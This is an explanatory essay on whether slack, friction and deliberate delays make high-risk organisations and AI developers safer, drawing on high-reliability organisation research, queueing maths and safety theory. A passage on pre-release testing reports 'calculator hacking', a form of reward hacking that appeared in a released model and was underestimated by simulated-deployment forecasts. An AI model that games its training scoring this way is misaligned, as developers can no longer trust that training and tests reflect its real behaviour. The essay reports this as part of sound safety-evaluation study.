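# Slack and deliberate delay in development: does inefficiency make high-risk organisations, including AI companies, safer?

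## What do slack, friction and high reliability mean?

Some organisations have a reputation for running dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. The usual examples are air traffic control, the flight decks of American aircraft carriers and certain nuclear power stations. Researchers who studied them on site in the 1980s found backup systems, repeated cross-checks and, on the carriers, crew members who watched others work, all of which a manager could have cut as waste.

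Whether the cuts would have been a mistake depends on what the extra capacity was doing. It may have made the organisations safer, because people with time to spare notice faults early. Or the organisations may have needed the extra staff hours for careful training and strict procedures, which may prevent accidents while the idle time between them does not. Or the extra capacity may have been waste, which survives in navies and public utilities because no competitor forces them to economise. The same uncertainty now applies to AI companies, which compete to release models quickly and have begun to delay some of them on purpose.

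### Kinds of slack

Slack is people, time, money or equipment beyond what current output needs. The Drucker Forum's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* gives examples from ordinary firms. Buffer stocks of parts keep production going while someone solves a minor supply problem. Slack also includes having slightly more staff than the workload needs, and any idle resource that managers can use immediately in an emergency.

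Time slack is working time not committed to production, which can go to checking, investigation or repair. A maintenance crew with six hours of scheduled work in an eight-hour shift has two hours of it. Slack in staff means having more people than the work needs on an ordinary day. Slack in equipment, which engineers call redundancy, means having a duplicate, such as a second pump or generator, ready in case the main one stops. Financial slack is money beyond what current obligations require. It can buy the other kinds, though slowly, since a new engineer may need months of training before being much help in a crisis.

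Another kind of slack, "conceptual slack", means having several competing interpretations of the same evidence. An organisation has it when people keep debating what a strange reading means after someone has offered a workable explanation. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency, mentions adversarial reviews as one way to keep such debates going. It also describes staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, who remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail. Conceptual slack takes up staff hours, as other kinds of slack do, but it isn't visible in a budget.

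"Beyond what current output needs" is hard to apply because the answer depends on the period considered. A reserve operator is surplus on a quiet day but indispensable when two alarms go off together. That operator counts as slack over a week, but as ordinary capacity for a rare kind of work over twenty years. Some of what an efficiency review labels as excess is this kind of capacity and some is real idleness, and a reviewer cannot tell which is which from a staffing table.

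*Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 samples from 66 earlier studies, found that firms with more slack tended to have better financial results. This suggests that slack is not a pure waste of money. The pattern held for available slack, such as cash in hand; recoverable slack, such as generous overheads within running costs; and potential slack, such as the ability to borrow. But profitable firms build up cash, so the good results may come before the slack. The analysis was also not designed to measure safety, and profit is a poor proxy for it.

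### Friction, useful and useless

Productive friction is a step that deliberately slows work to catch or prevent errors, such as a review, an approval or a waiting period. For an AI company, a waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before the company may release a new model or put it to a given use. An everyday example of productive friction is an email program that holds each message for ten seconds after the sender presses send. The delay causes almost no inconvenience, and it often gives the sender enough time to remember a missing attachment.

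MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* calls such steps "speed bumps" and reports an experiment with them by Renée Richardson Gosline, a research scientist at the school, and a team at the consulting firm Accenture. Employees did a writing task with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-generated text. A medium level of friction led them to check the text more closely without slowing them down much. This result doesn't support adding steps without limit.

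Some friction serves no purpose. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Karlene Roberts retells an old army story, which she admits is apocryphal, about an officer watching an American artillery crew drill on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fires, one man stands off to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody can say why until a veteran of the previous war explains that the man is holding the horses, which the crew no longer has. Roberts, who was one of the researchers who studied the carriers and power plants, thinks they probably contained steps like this too, but her team knew little of their history and so had no good way of spotting them. An extra check in a safe organisation may therefore not be a reason for its safety.

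Friction and slack are easy to confuse because both look inefficient. Friction delays a step, while slack is the spare capacity that lets people use the delay to check the work. A rule that every design must wait for a reviewer's signature is friction, but a reviewer with forty other designs to sign that day can't check each one properly. A team with idle engineers has slack, but if the work never stops for them to check it, they may well find a fault only after the product has been released.

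AI companies have already faced this problem. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had earlier told Fortune (2026), more bluntly, that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he said companies had to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

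When Anthropic later put off training its next model, in November 2026, it also assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens from the teams that train and run its models. A delay may create some of the slack it needs, since people who are not busy with a training run have time for other work.

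### Normal accidents and the organisations that seemed to avoid them

The academic dispute began with the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory from the case in a 1984 book. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) outlines the theory in terms of two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that parts affect each other quickly, which leaves little time or room to recover from a fault.

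A system accident, in Perrow's sense, begins when several minor faults, each trivial alone and each with a backup, happen at about the same time and interact. The operators face readings that make no sense. In a loosely coupled system they have time to work out what is going on, but in a tightly coupled one the disturbance spreads through several parts before anyone understands what happened in the first. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, distinguishes system accidents from ordinary component failures by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have system accidents, which are "normal" in the sense of inevitable, not frequent.

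In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that the usual remedy of adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex and so may create new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that some systems of this type should not exist if an accident would be catastrophic.

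According to the theory, slack can make a system safer or more dangerous. Extra time and buffers loosen the coupling, but extra equipment adds parts that can interact. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one.

The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's definition of tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". If tight coupling is simply the absence of slack, the claim that slack reduces system accidents is close to true by definition, which limits Perrow's usefulness as evidence for slack. Only evidence from plants can show whether a larger payroll or a longer schedule loosens the coupling inside a given plant.

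In the mid-1980s another group, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that would be expected to have had disasters but had not. They chose Navy carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged flight operations at sea the most extreme of these cases. They accepted that Perrow's pessimism was well grounded in both experience and theory. Yet the carrier crews, many of them young and inexperienced, did hazardous work every day and seemed almost never to fail at it.

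This work produced the term high-reliability organisation (HRO), which means an organisation that runs hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its exposure would suggest. An HRO cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because the harm from a major failure would outweigh anything learned from it, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, which summarises a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini.

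The idea drew criticism early on, and some of it is hard to dismiss. Roberts first proposed identifying these organisations by counting the times they could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organisation qualified if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and they note that carrier landings, the field's prime example, have a relatively high rate.

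Another weakness, which Roberts herself concedes, is that researchers usually choose organisations they believe to be reliable and then describe what they find there. Even if all of these organisations have spare staff, that shows little about whether spare staff make them reliable unless someone also counts the spare staff in organisations that had major accidents.

Dulac and colleagues also deny that the Berkeley cases refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep ample distance between aircraft so that they can correct a mistake before it matters, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. They argue that these systems are safe because they are loosely coupled, which is the reason Perrow would have given. This is a stronger defence of slack than anything the Berkeley group claimed, since it makes the spare distance and the option to wait the main explanation of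 the safety record.

In 1999 Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley researchers early on, published a paper with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld that moved attention from structures to habits of mind. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* sets out the five that they described:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat every lapse and near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) as news about the health of the whole system.
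- Reluctance to simplify interpretations: they keep rival explanations open and double-check the convenient one.
- Sensitivity to operations: they maintain a shared picture of what is happening in the work at that moment.
- Commitment to resilience: they build the ability to contain surprises that planning missed, and to recover from them.
- Underspecification of structures: decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed this "deference to expertise".

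Conceptual slack belongs to the second habit. None of the five habits is a quantity of staff or money, but someone needs time to investigate near misses and argue for unpopular explanations. The first habit also needs people to report their own mistakes. Blame-free review supports this by investigating the causes of a failure without punishing people for honest mistakes.

The list is not complete. *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that Weick and Sutcliffe leave out factors that other accounts rank highly, and redundancy, which Roberts includes among the early findings, is not a separate item. There is also little measurement of the principles' effects. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer for American hospitals, says that few studies report how they affect patient safety. One Canadian health system recorded fewer falls, pressure injuries and infections a year after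 it adopted a five-point high-reliability programme. But a programme of that size changes many things at once, and any of them could have caused the improvement.

### Where a delay can go in building an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developers build it in stages and can stop at each one. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports Amodei's 2024 account of the first three stages: months of pretraining on tens of thousands of specialised chips, then fine-tuning, then internal tests and outside audits. Developers often use a model internally while they are still testing it, so the stages are less strictly ordered than the table below suggests.

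| Stage | What happens | Where a delay can go |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns from very large amounts of data, in the first and largest stage of training | Before the run starts |
| Later training | Developers shape its behaviour, for example by having people score its answers | Before a new training method goes in |
| Testing | Staff and outside groups look for dangerous abilities and faults | In the testing itself, which can run longer |
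| Internal use | The company's own staff put the model to work | Before staff get access |
| Release | Customers get access | Before the launch |

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is at the top of the table. The company moved the start of pretraining to January, a wait of at least six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if its progress on safety falls short. The law that Amodei proposes would also add checks further down the table. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release.

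The timing of a delay affects what people can do with it. A company that waits just before release has a finished model to examine, but staff may already be using the model and thieves can try to steal it. Waiting before pretraining postpones these risks, but researchers don't yet have the new model to examine, so they have to spend the time on security, training methods and studying older models.

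## How could spare time and people prevent accidents?

Staff with spare hours might investigate an incident before the same fault causes another, or watch a new system long enough for a hidden fault to appear. Spare time may also ease the pressure that makes shortcuts habitual, and staff may be less likely to postpone maintenance to meet a deadline. The worked examples below use made-up numbers to illustrate how large these effects could be, so they are not estimates for any real organisation.

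### Queues of incidents

Suppose a safety team can investigate ten incidents a week and staff report five on average. The team is idle half the time, and an efficiency review might well propose halving it. Its capacity would then equal the average rate of reports, and the backlog would tend to grow without limit.

The reason comes from queueing theory, the branch of probability theory that deals with waiting lines. For a single team that takes cases in order of arrival, the basic formula is:

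mean time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are in cases per week. The result is the number of weeks from the report to the end of the investigation, including any wait before work starts. Five reports a week give 1/(10 − 5) = 0.2 weeks, or one working day. Nine reports a week give one week and 9.5 give two, so an increase of about 6% in the workload doubles the time.

| Reports per week | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to completion | Average number of open cases | Chance that a case takes over two weeks |
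|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 | 2% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 | 37% |

The investigation itself takes half a day on average in every row. The rest of the time is waiting, which builds up because reports come in clumps. A team with free hours soon catches up after a bad week, while a team that is almost always busy carries the excess forward. If 20 extra cases arrive at once, the team with five ordinary reports a week needs about four weeks to clear them. The team with 9.5 can clear only half an extra case a week, so it needs about 40 weeks.

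The formula holds if reports arrive at random and independently, if many investigations are short and a few are very long, and if the average rates stay steady long enough for the queue to settle. If incidents arrived at fixed intervals and each took exactly half a day, the team could run at 95% of capacity with no queue. Real incidents are less regular, and they can cluster more than random arrivals would, since one fault may set off several reports in a day. The figures are therefore rough, but the steep rise near full capacity appears in any queue with much variation.

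A fault usually stays in place while the report about it waits. If the fault recurs every two weeks on average, a two-week completion time allows one repeat per investigation, and a one-day completion time allows one repeat per ten investigations. Managers can get part of this benefit without hiring anyone by investigating serious cases first. The average time stays the same, and cases that look trivial wait longer. This is often sensible, but a near miss may look trivial until someone investigates it.

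Queues also make normally separate parts of an organisation depend on each other. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes this in hospitals. The title is nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water and suddenly become hard to control. In one American hospital, a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still taken by a man who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to fetch him. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

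A few empty beds would have stopped one problem from causing the next, which is what loosening the coupling means in practice. Because the hospital was full, staff also became less careful and routinely started operations before an intensive care bed was available. In another case, a team anaesthetised a patient and then had to cancel the operation because the bed they expected did not come free.

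Cook and Rasmussen conclude that saturation makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee, but they argue from cases and give no accident rates. They acknowledge that a full hospital may do better financially, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. They also found staff creating private reserves, for example by claiming that an empty bed was still being cleaned, which helps one unit cope but keeps the hospital as a whole full.

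### Waiting for hidden faults

An investigating team can have plenty of free time and nothing to investigate, because the fault has not shown itself yet. Suppose that a certain fault takes 30 days on average to appear, and that its chance of appearing on any given day stays the same for as long as it remains hidden. A hold of T days then reveals it with probability:

1 − e^(−T/30)

Here e is about 2.718. The probability of finding the fault is about 37% with a 14-day hold, 63% with 30 days and 86% with 60 days. Each further day adds less than the one before, so extending the hold from 14 to 28 days adds only 23 percentage points.

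A hold that passes without incident is reassuring, though perhaps less than it feels. If engineers initially put the chance that the system has such a fault at 50%, 14 uneventful days should lower their estimate to about 39%, and 60 days to about 12%.

Software engineers use the same curve to predict how many faults they will find by testing. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives the Goel-Okumoto model as m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), where m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, a is the number that endless testing would find, and b is the detection rate. If a program has 20 faults that each take 30 days on average to appear, testing during a 14-day hold should find seven or eight of them, and a 60-day hold about 17.

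According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), this curve holds only if every fault has the same constant chance of appearing and engineers repair each one instantly and perfectly. In practice, a repair takes time and may introduce a new fault, so engineers have almost no time to deal with a problem that appears on day 13 of a 14-day hold. Other models relax the assumption that faults are alike and independent. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) describes one in which finding some faults makes others detectable, and another in which people use some functions of a program more often than others.

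Slow reporting weakens short holds more than long ones. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* includes a version of the formula for faults that staff report late or that other faults mask: m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)). This version adds a second wait that is as long on average as the first. If a fault takes 30 days on average to appear and another 30 for a report to reach the right people, a 14-day hold catches it only 8% of the time, compared with 37% if the report arrives immediately. A 60-day hold still catches it 59% of the time. An overloaded investigating team can cause the same problem, since a short hold may end before the team reaches the report.

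The most serious problem is that many faults appear only in real use, so waiting won't reveal them if nobody uses the system during the hold. The 30 days in the example assume a certain amount and kind of use. AI models are an extreme case because developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

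Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p of one in a million per query. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and running 1,000 new queries every day for 14 days raises the chance to 1.4%. A billion queries from the public on the first day would produce about 1,000 such answers.

Testers can learn more from each query than whether the model passed or failed. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, which let them extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer could use a method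 like this to learn more from a short hold, if the test queries resemble what users will ask.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then searched the replies for misbehaviour. The researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was correct 92% of the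 time, compared with 54% for those tests.

The replayed conversations were still an imperfect substitute for release. They would have exposed "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the scoring used in training), before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings. Overall, their predictions for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

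### Drift towards the limit

Holds and investigations work only while people keep doing them properly. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers an explanation of why careful practice tends to decay without anyone deciding that it should. He treats an organisation's way of working as a point that moves around inside three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if it crosses the first, exceeds the workload that staff will accept if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

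Managers push for efficiency, which moves the organisation away from financial failure. Staff look for ways of working that take less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both tend to move it towards the boundary beyond which accidents happen, because people routinely try slightly different ways of doing a job and keep the cheaper and easier ones.

Layers of protection make this drift hard to see. In a plant with several safeguards, skipping one usually has no visible effect, because the others still hold. The safety of a shortcut depends on whether people in other departments have kept up their safeguards, which the person taking it can't easily check. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each made local decisions that saved time or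 money, and none could see how the decisions would combine. He interprets the court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl in the same way.

Slack could weaken both pushes. A company with money in reserve is further from financial failure, and a crew with free hours has less reason to skip a step. But the pressure for efficiency can also use up the slack. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", according to which every system operates at its capacity and people use any improvement to stretch it further. They also add a fourth line, inside the accident boundary, which marks the level of risk that people in the organisation consider acceptable. After a well-publicised accident this line moves sharply inwards, but it tends to move gradually outwards when staff cross it and nothing bad happens, so a long period without accidents may reduce the margin that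 had prevented them.

Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up, and he thought a safety campaign would work only for as long as it continued. He preferred to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise coping near it. He believed working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. If he is right, spare time is most useful when people spend it finding the boundary.

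The theory is hard to test because the accident boundary is invisible until somebody crosses it, and after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a series of small compromises that led up to it. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, proposes a way to measure drift in software systems and explains why it is hard to track with ordinary monitoring. Many useful signals are proportions, such as the share of a team's effort that goes to each kind of work, so a harmless trade-off can look like growing danger. Software also changes so often that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs.

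Another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, describes the same pressure within a single task. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) defines the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off as a choice between the resources people use to prepare for an activity and those they use to do it. Nobody can maximise both at once. When output has priority, people prepare less and use rules of thumb such as "normally OK, no need to check".

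Two of the shortcuts on his list are especially risky together. One is to assume that someone else will check the work later, and the other is to assume that someone else has already checked it. If an engineer relies on the first and a reviewer relies on the second, nobody checks the work. Adding a third person to check it may make matters worse, because the other two then have more reason to relax.

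Hollnagel also retells a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, about a worker who lost a thumb to a circular saw. His instructions were to push boards past the blade with a stick, but he used his fingers, about 20 times a day for three months. He had done this safely more than 1,500 times before the accident, so his experience gave him reason to think the stick was a waste of time.

Most such shortcuts do no harm, and many are useful. Hollnagel timed air traffic controllers in Frankfurt who slightly abbreviated a greeting and instruction, which took 3.0 seconds instead of 4.7. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 radio messages for each, saving one second per message frees 11 minutes an hour. More generally, Hollnagel (2014) points out that people who finish a task quickly create slack, which they can use to deal with surprises or to think and learn. Efficiency can therefore create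 slack, and a campaign against every shortcut could remove some of it.

AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009) notes in a review of Hollnagel's book that workers often follow every rule to the letter as a mild form of strike, because doing so slows the organisation down. Hollnagel (2014) suggests insisting on thoroughness where one part of a system hands over to another, if that handover is known to be critical. By this reasoning, an hour of slack at a critical handover may do more for safety than several hours spread evenly across the organisation.

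### The capability trap

Maintenance, training and documentation are easy to postpone because the harm from neglecting them comes later. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines how this delay leads organisations to neglect such work. Its theory is based on more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and on computer models of what was observed in them.

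They treat capability, meaning how much good work an hour of effort produces, as a stock. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, like water in a bath. Time spent on improvement and maintenance feeds the inflow. The outflow is erosion, as machines wear out and procedures become outdated. In symbols:

output = time spent working × capability

change in capability = investment − erosion

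A crew that skips maintenance gains production time immediately, while its capability falls gradually. Suppose a crew works 40 hours a week, spending eight on maintenance that keeps its capability steady and 32 on production. At ten units an hour, it makes 320 units a week. If it drops maintenance, output rises to 400. If capability then erodes by 2% a week, weekly output is back to 320 after about 11 weeks and down to 236 after half a year. The crew's total output stays ahead of what it would have been with maintenance for more than five months, so a manager who changes jobs before then leaves with an excellent production record.

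Repenning and Sterman call the early gain a "grace period". A vicious circle can follow. Falling capability makes the crew miss its targets, so managers press for more production, which leaves even less time for maintenance. The reverse can also happen, because better equipment and methods free up time for further improvement. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often reserved the time saved for this purpose. Most of the organisations fell into the vicious circle.

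Managers have trouble noticing that pressure erodes their staff's capability, because output rises at first. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who wants six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six more hours of output and concludes that the staff had been slacking, though only two of those hours came from working harder. When capability falls months later, the manager is likely to blame the staff again.

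The trap also stops people from sharing information. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because they all hid known defects in the hope that a colleague would have to confess first. The delay in finding those defects raised costs and often compromised quality.

These case studies were about output and quality, but *The Capability Trap* extends their findings to accidents, suggesting that the same process lay behind the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. Applying the findings to accidents is reasonable where the neglected work is also a safeguard, as with inspections, alarms or test equipment. It is weaker where safety and output depend on different skills, because managers may never see the drop in output that eventually alerts a factory manager to the problem.

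Slack helps an organisation get out of the trap because improvement takes people away from production for some of the time, so output falls before it rises. An organisation with no reserves sees the dip, decides that the programme has failed and abandons it. The length of the dip depends on the work. Repenning and Sterman report that improving a simple process, such as the yield of machines in a workshop, takes a few months, while improving a complex one, such as product development, can take several years. A pause of a few weeks may be long enough to find a fault, but it is too short to rebuild much capability.

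### When a delay can help

A delay meant to catch faults works only if it produces information, someone has the job of examining that information, and what they find can change the decision.

Waiting yields information about a fault only if the system is in realistic use or researchers are studying it in a way that could expose the fault. Using a delay to repair a known fault is easier because people don't have to find the fault first.

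The assigned reviewer also needs free time, since someone with a two-week backlog cannot contribute much during a two-week hold. A principle Rasmussen borrowed from control engineering applies here: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

A hold prevents harm only if the fault appears, staff notice it and managers act, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. The fault that takes 30 days on average to appear will do so during a 60-day hold 86% of the time. If staff notice it half the time and managers act on half of what staff notice, the hold prevents harm in about 22% of cases. The fault appears during a 14-day hold only 37% of the time, but if staff notice it nine times in ten and managers act on nine-tenths of what staff notice, the shorter hold prevents harm in about 30% of cases.

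Managers are most likely to act on a finding if they have decided in advance what would make them postpone, repair or cancel. Otherwise they have to judge it as the launch date approaches, when the pressure that Rasmussen described is strongest. If nobody can move the date, a finding may still help the company warn its customers or switch off a feature. But if the fault is in the product itself, staff may discover it on the tenth day of the hold and still have to release it on the fourteenth.

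## What did studies of high-reliability organisations find about slack?

When the Berkeley group began its fieldwork in the mid-1980s, most research on dangerous technology dealt with disasters, but the group wanted to observe ordinary days. According to Bourrier's history of the project, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), the group chose organisations that it believed had the properties of a high-reliability organisation and never planned to take a large sample.

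Three senior researchers studied two aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*, over three years. They went to sea for five to ten days at a time, learned jobs in different parts of the ship and typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Bourrier found few other details of their methods in print, so outsiders can't easily check how the researchers got from their notes to their conclusions.

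### Aircraft carriers

Rochlin and colleagues found that aircraft carriers had slack in the number of people watching each task and in the time crews spent training before a deployment. Nobody on the flight deck had idle hours during flight operations. A senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport on a busy day, shrunk to one short runway, with planes taking off and landing at half the usual interval. The runway rocks and is wet with salt water and oil, and half the crew have never seen an aeroplane up close.

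Almost everyone who helps to land an aircraft on a carrier takes part in a constant conversation over several radio and telephone channels, so somebody will probably notice if something is out of place. In the room where officers direct the ship in combat, Rochlin and colleagues saw several people "just watching" each other's work. Some teams, such as those on the bridge, normally ran below capacity so that they could take over the tasks of a team that failed. Most of the officers could also do several other jobs in an emergency.

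This backup needed fewer extra people than it might seem. Space is tight on a ship and the Navy can't easily add departments, so many of the backups were people with other main jobs. Rochlin and colleagues considered this a remarkably efficient use of a limited crew. Only part of the backup counts as slack, because an officer who knows three jobs may be fully occupied with one of them and have no spare hours, unlike a team running below capacity. The carriers are therefore evidence for training people in several jobs as much as for employing extra people.

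Training took far more time. Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months or so, and half the officers left each year, so everyone except the most junior was teaching as well as learning. After a refit, the crew spent many weeks practising with single aircraft, and many more gradually increasing the number in the air. This time was slack in the sense that the ship was not yet available for its main task.

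The Navy once shortened this preparation by two weeks to save money, on a carrier that the researchers were following. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise in mid-ocean. They succeeded, though the referees adjusted the evaluation to allow for the unfinished training. Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher", and morale suffered for some time afterwards. This is the closest the carrier study comes to a test of slack, because the Navy removed a known amount of it for a reason unrelated to safety. But the researchers judged the risks from observation and published no count of near misses, and the difficulty of the exercise may explain some of what they saw.

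Unusually for a military organisation, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if he saw danger, without first asking a superior. Officers might criticise his judgement later, but they did not punish him for a mistaken stop, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right.

Rochlin and colleagues considered stability, routine and a lack of challenge major threats to reliability because they make people complacent. On the carriers, new officers regularly arrived with new ideas and long-serving petty officers argued for the old ways, so the crew kept re-examining even standard procedures. The researchers credited the high turnover with much of the ships' effectiveness, although it also caused confusion and wasted experience. By this reasoning, a crew with more free time and fewer changes might have become less careful.

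### Air traffic control and Diablo Canyon

Air traffic controllers had a similar way of adding people at busy moments, which La Porte and Consolini described in their 1991 paper. When traffic grew heavy, colleagues and supervisors gathered behind a controller and watched the same screen for signs of trouble. Helpers can do this only if their own screens don't need them, so the practice depends on having more qualified people in the room than average traffic requires. Controllers also trained continually, which let them rehearse situations they rarely met.

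The research team spent more than 100 person-days at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant over six months from autumn 1989, watching operations at all hours and interviewing staff from control operators to senior managers. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes how the plant controlled radiation during refuelling, when the reactor is open and workers can absorb a dose quickly. Workers who exceed the legal limit are barred from such jobs for the rest of the refuelling, which may last three months, or possibly barred for a year.

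Radiation protection staff tracked the doses of hundreds of workers each day. Anyone on their team who saw a dangerous practice was supposed to halt the refuelling until someone had solved the problem and written it up. Nobody could appeal the decision. Each of the plant's two reactors earned about $2.4 million a day at full power, so a halt that delayed the restart was expensive. One member of the team admitted that stopping work was "sometimes pretty sticky".

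La Porte and Thomas found a plant that set itself stricter standards than the regulator's and kept looking for the root causes of its errors. They had thought that managers in this position might well press staff to bend the standards. A senior manager said that when inspectors arrived expecting a cover-up, he gave them a list of his four or five most serious problems and asked them to check whether his solutions were working.

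Spare staff may not be the main reason for this candour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, could fine the plant heavily or shut it down for a violation, so even an expensive stop might cost less than a violation. La Porte and Thomas also warn that they studied only one of the roughly 70 utilities that ran the country's 110 reactors, and they don't claim that the plant was typical.

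Paul Schulman, a member of the Diablo Canyon team, made the most direct argument about slack in a 1993 paper, *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability*. He distinguished between spare resources, conceptual slack and "control slack", which is people's freedom to act outside the formal chain of command. Rules cover the situations their writers foresaw. Staff in a complicated plant keep meeting other situations, which they handle by negotiating across departments, and this takes time and some freedom to adjust.

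Schulman argued that managers cannot make up for lost spare time and people by tightening rules, because tighter rules also take away the freedom staff need when something unforeseen happens. His evidence came from one plant that still had its slack, so he could not observe tighter rules failing to replace it.

### A safe plant after a budget cut

Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge* (1999), studied a plant that lost some of its resources. They first reviewed several statistical studies of American nuclear plants, including some of their own. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, so they used "significant events", the NRC's category for unexpected plant behaviour, deterioration of important safety equipment, complicated shutdowns and unplanned releases of radioactivity.

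Across 74 nuclear plants between 1980 and 1985, a low return on assets (a company's profit relative to the value of what it owns) tended to be followed by more significant events. The order in time matters because safety problems also lead plants to spend more, which can make the spending itself look dangerous. Plants that the NRC put on its "watch list" because it suspected they had the worst safety problems raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77% between 1985 and 1989, compared with 36% at other plants.

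Marcus and Nichols advise caution about the result for the 74 plants, because the analysis included many variables for so few plants, and some of the variables may have been correlated. Profit is also an indirect measure of slack. Bad management might cause both low profits and more safety problems at a utility, and using profits from an earlier period would not rule this out.

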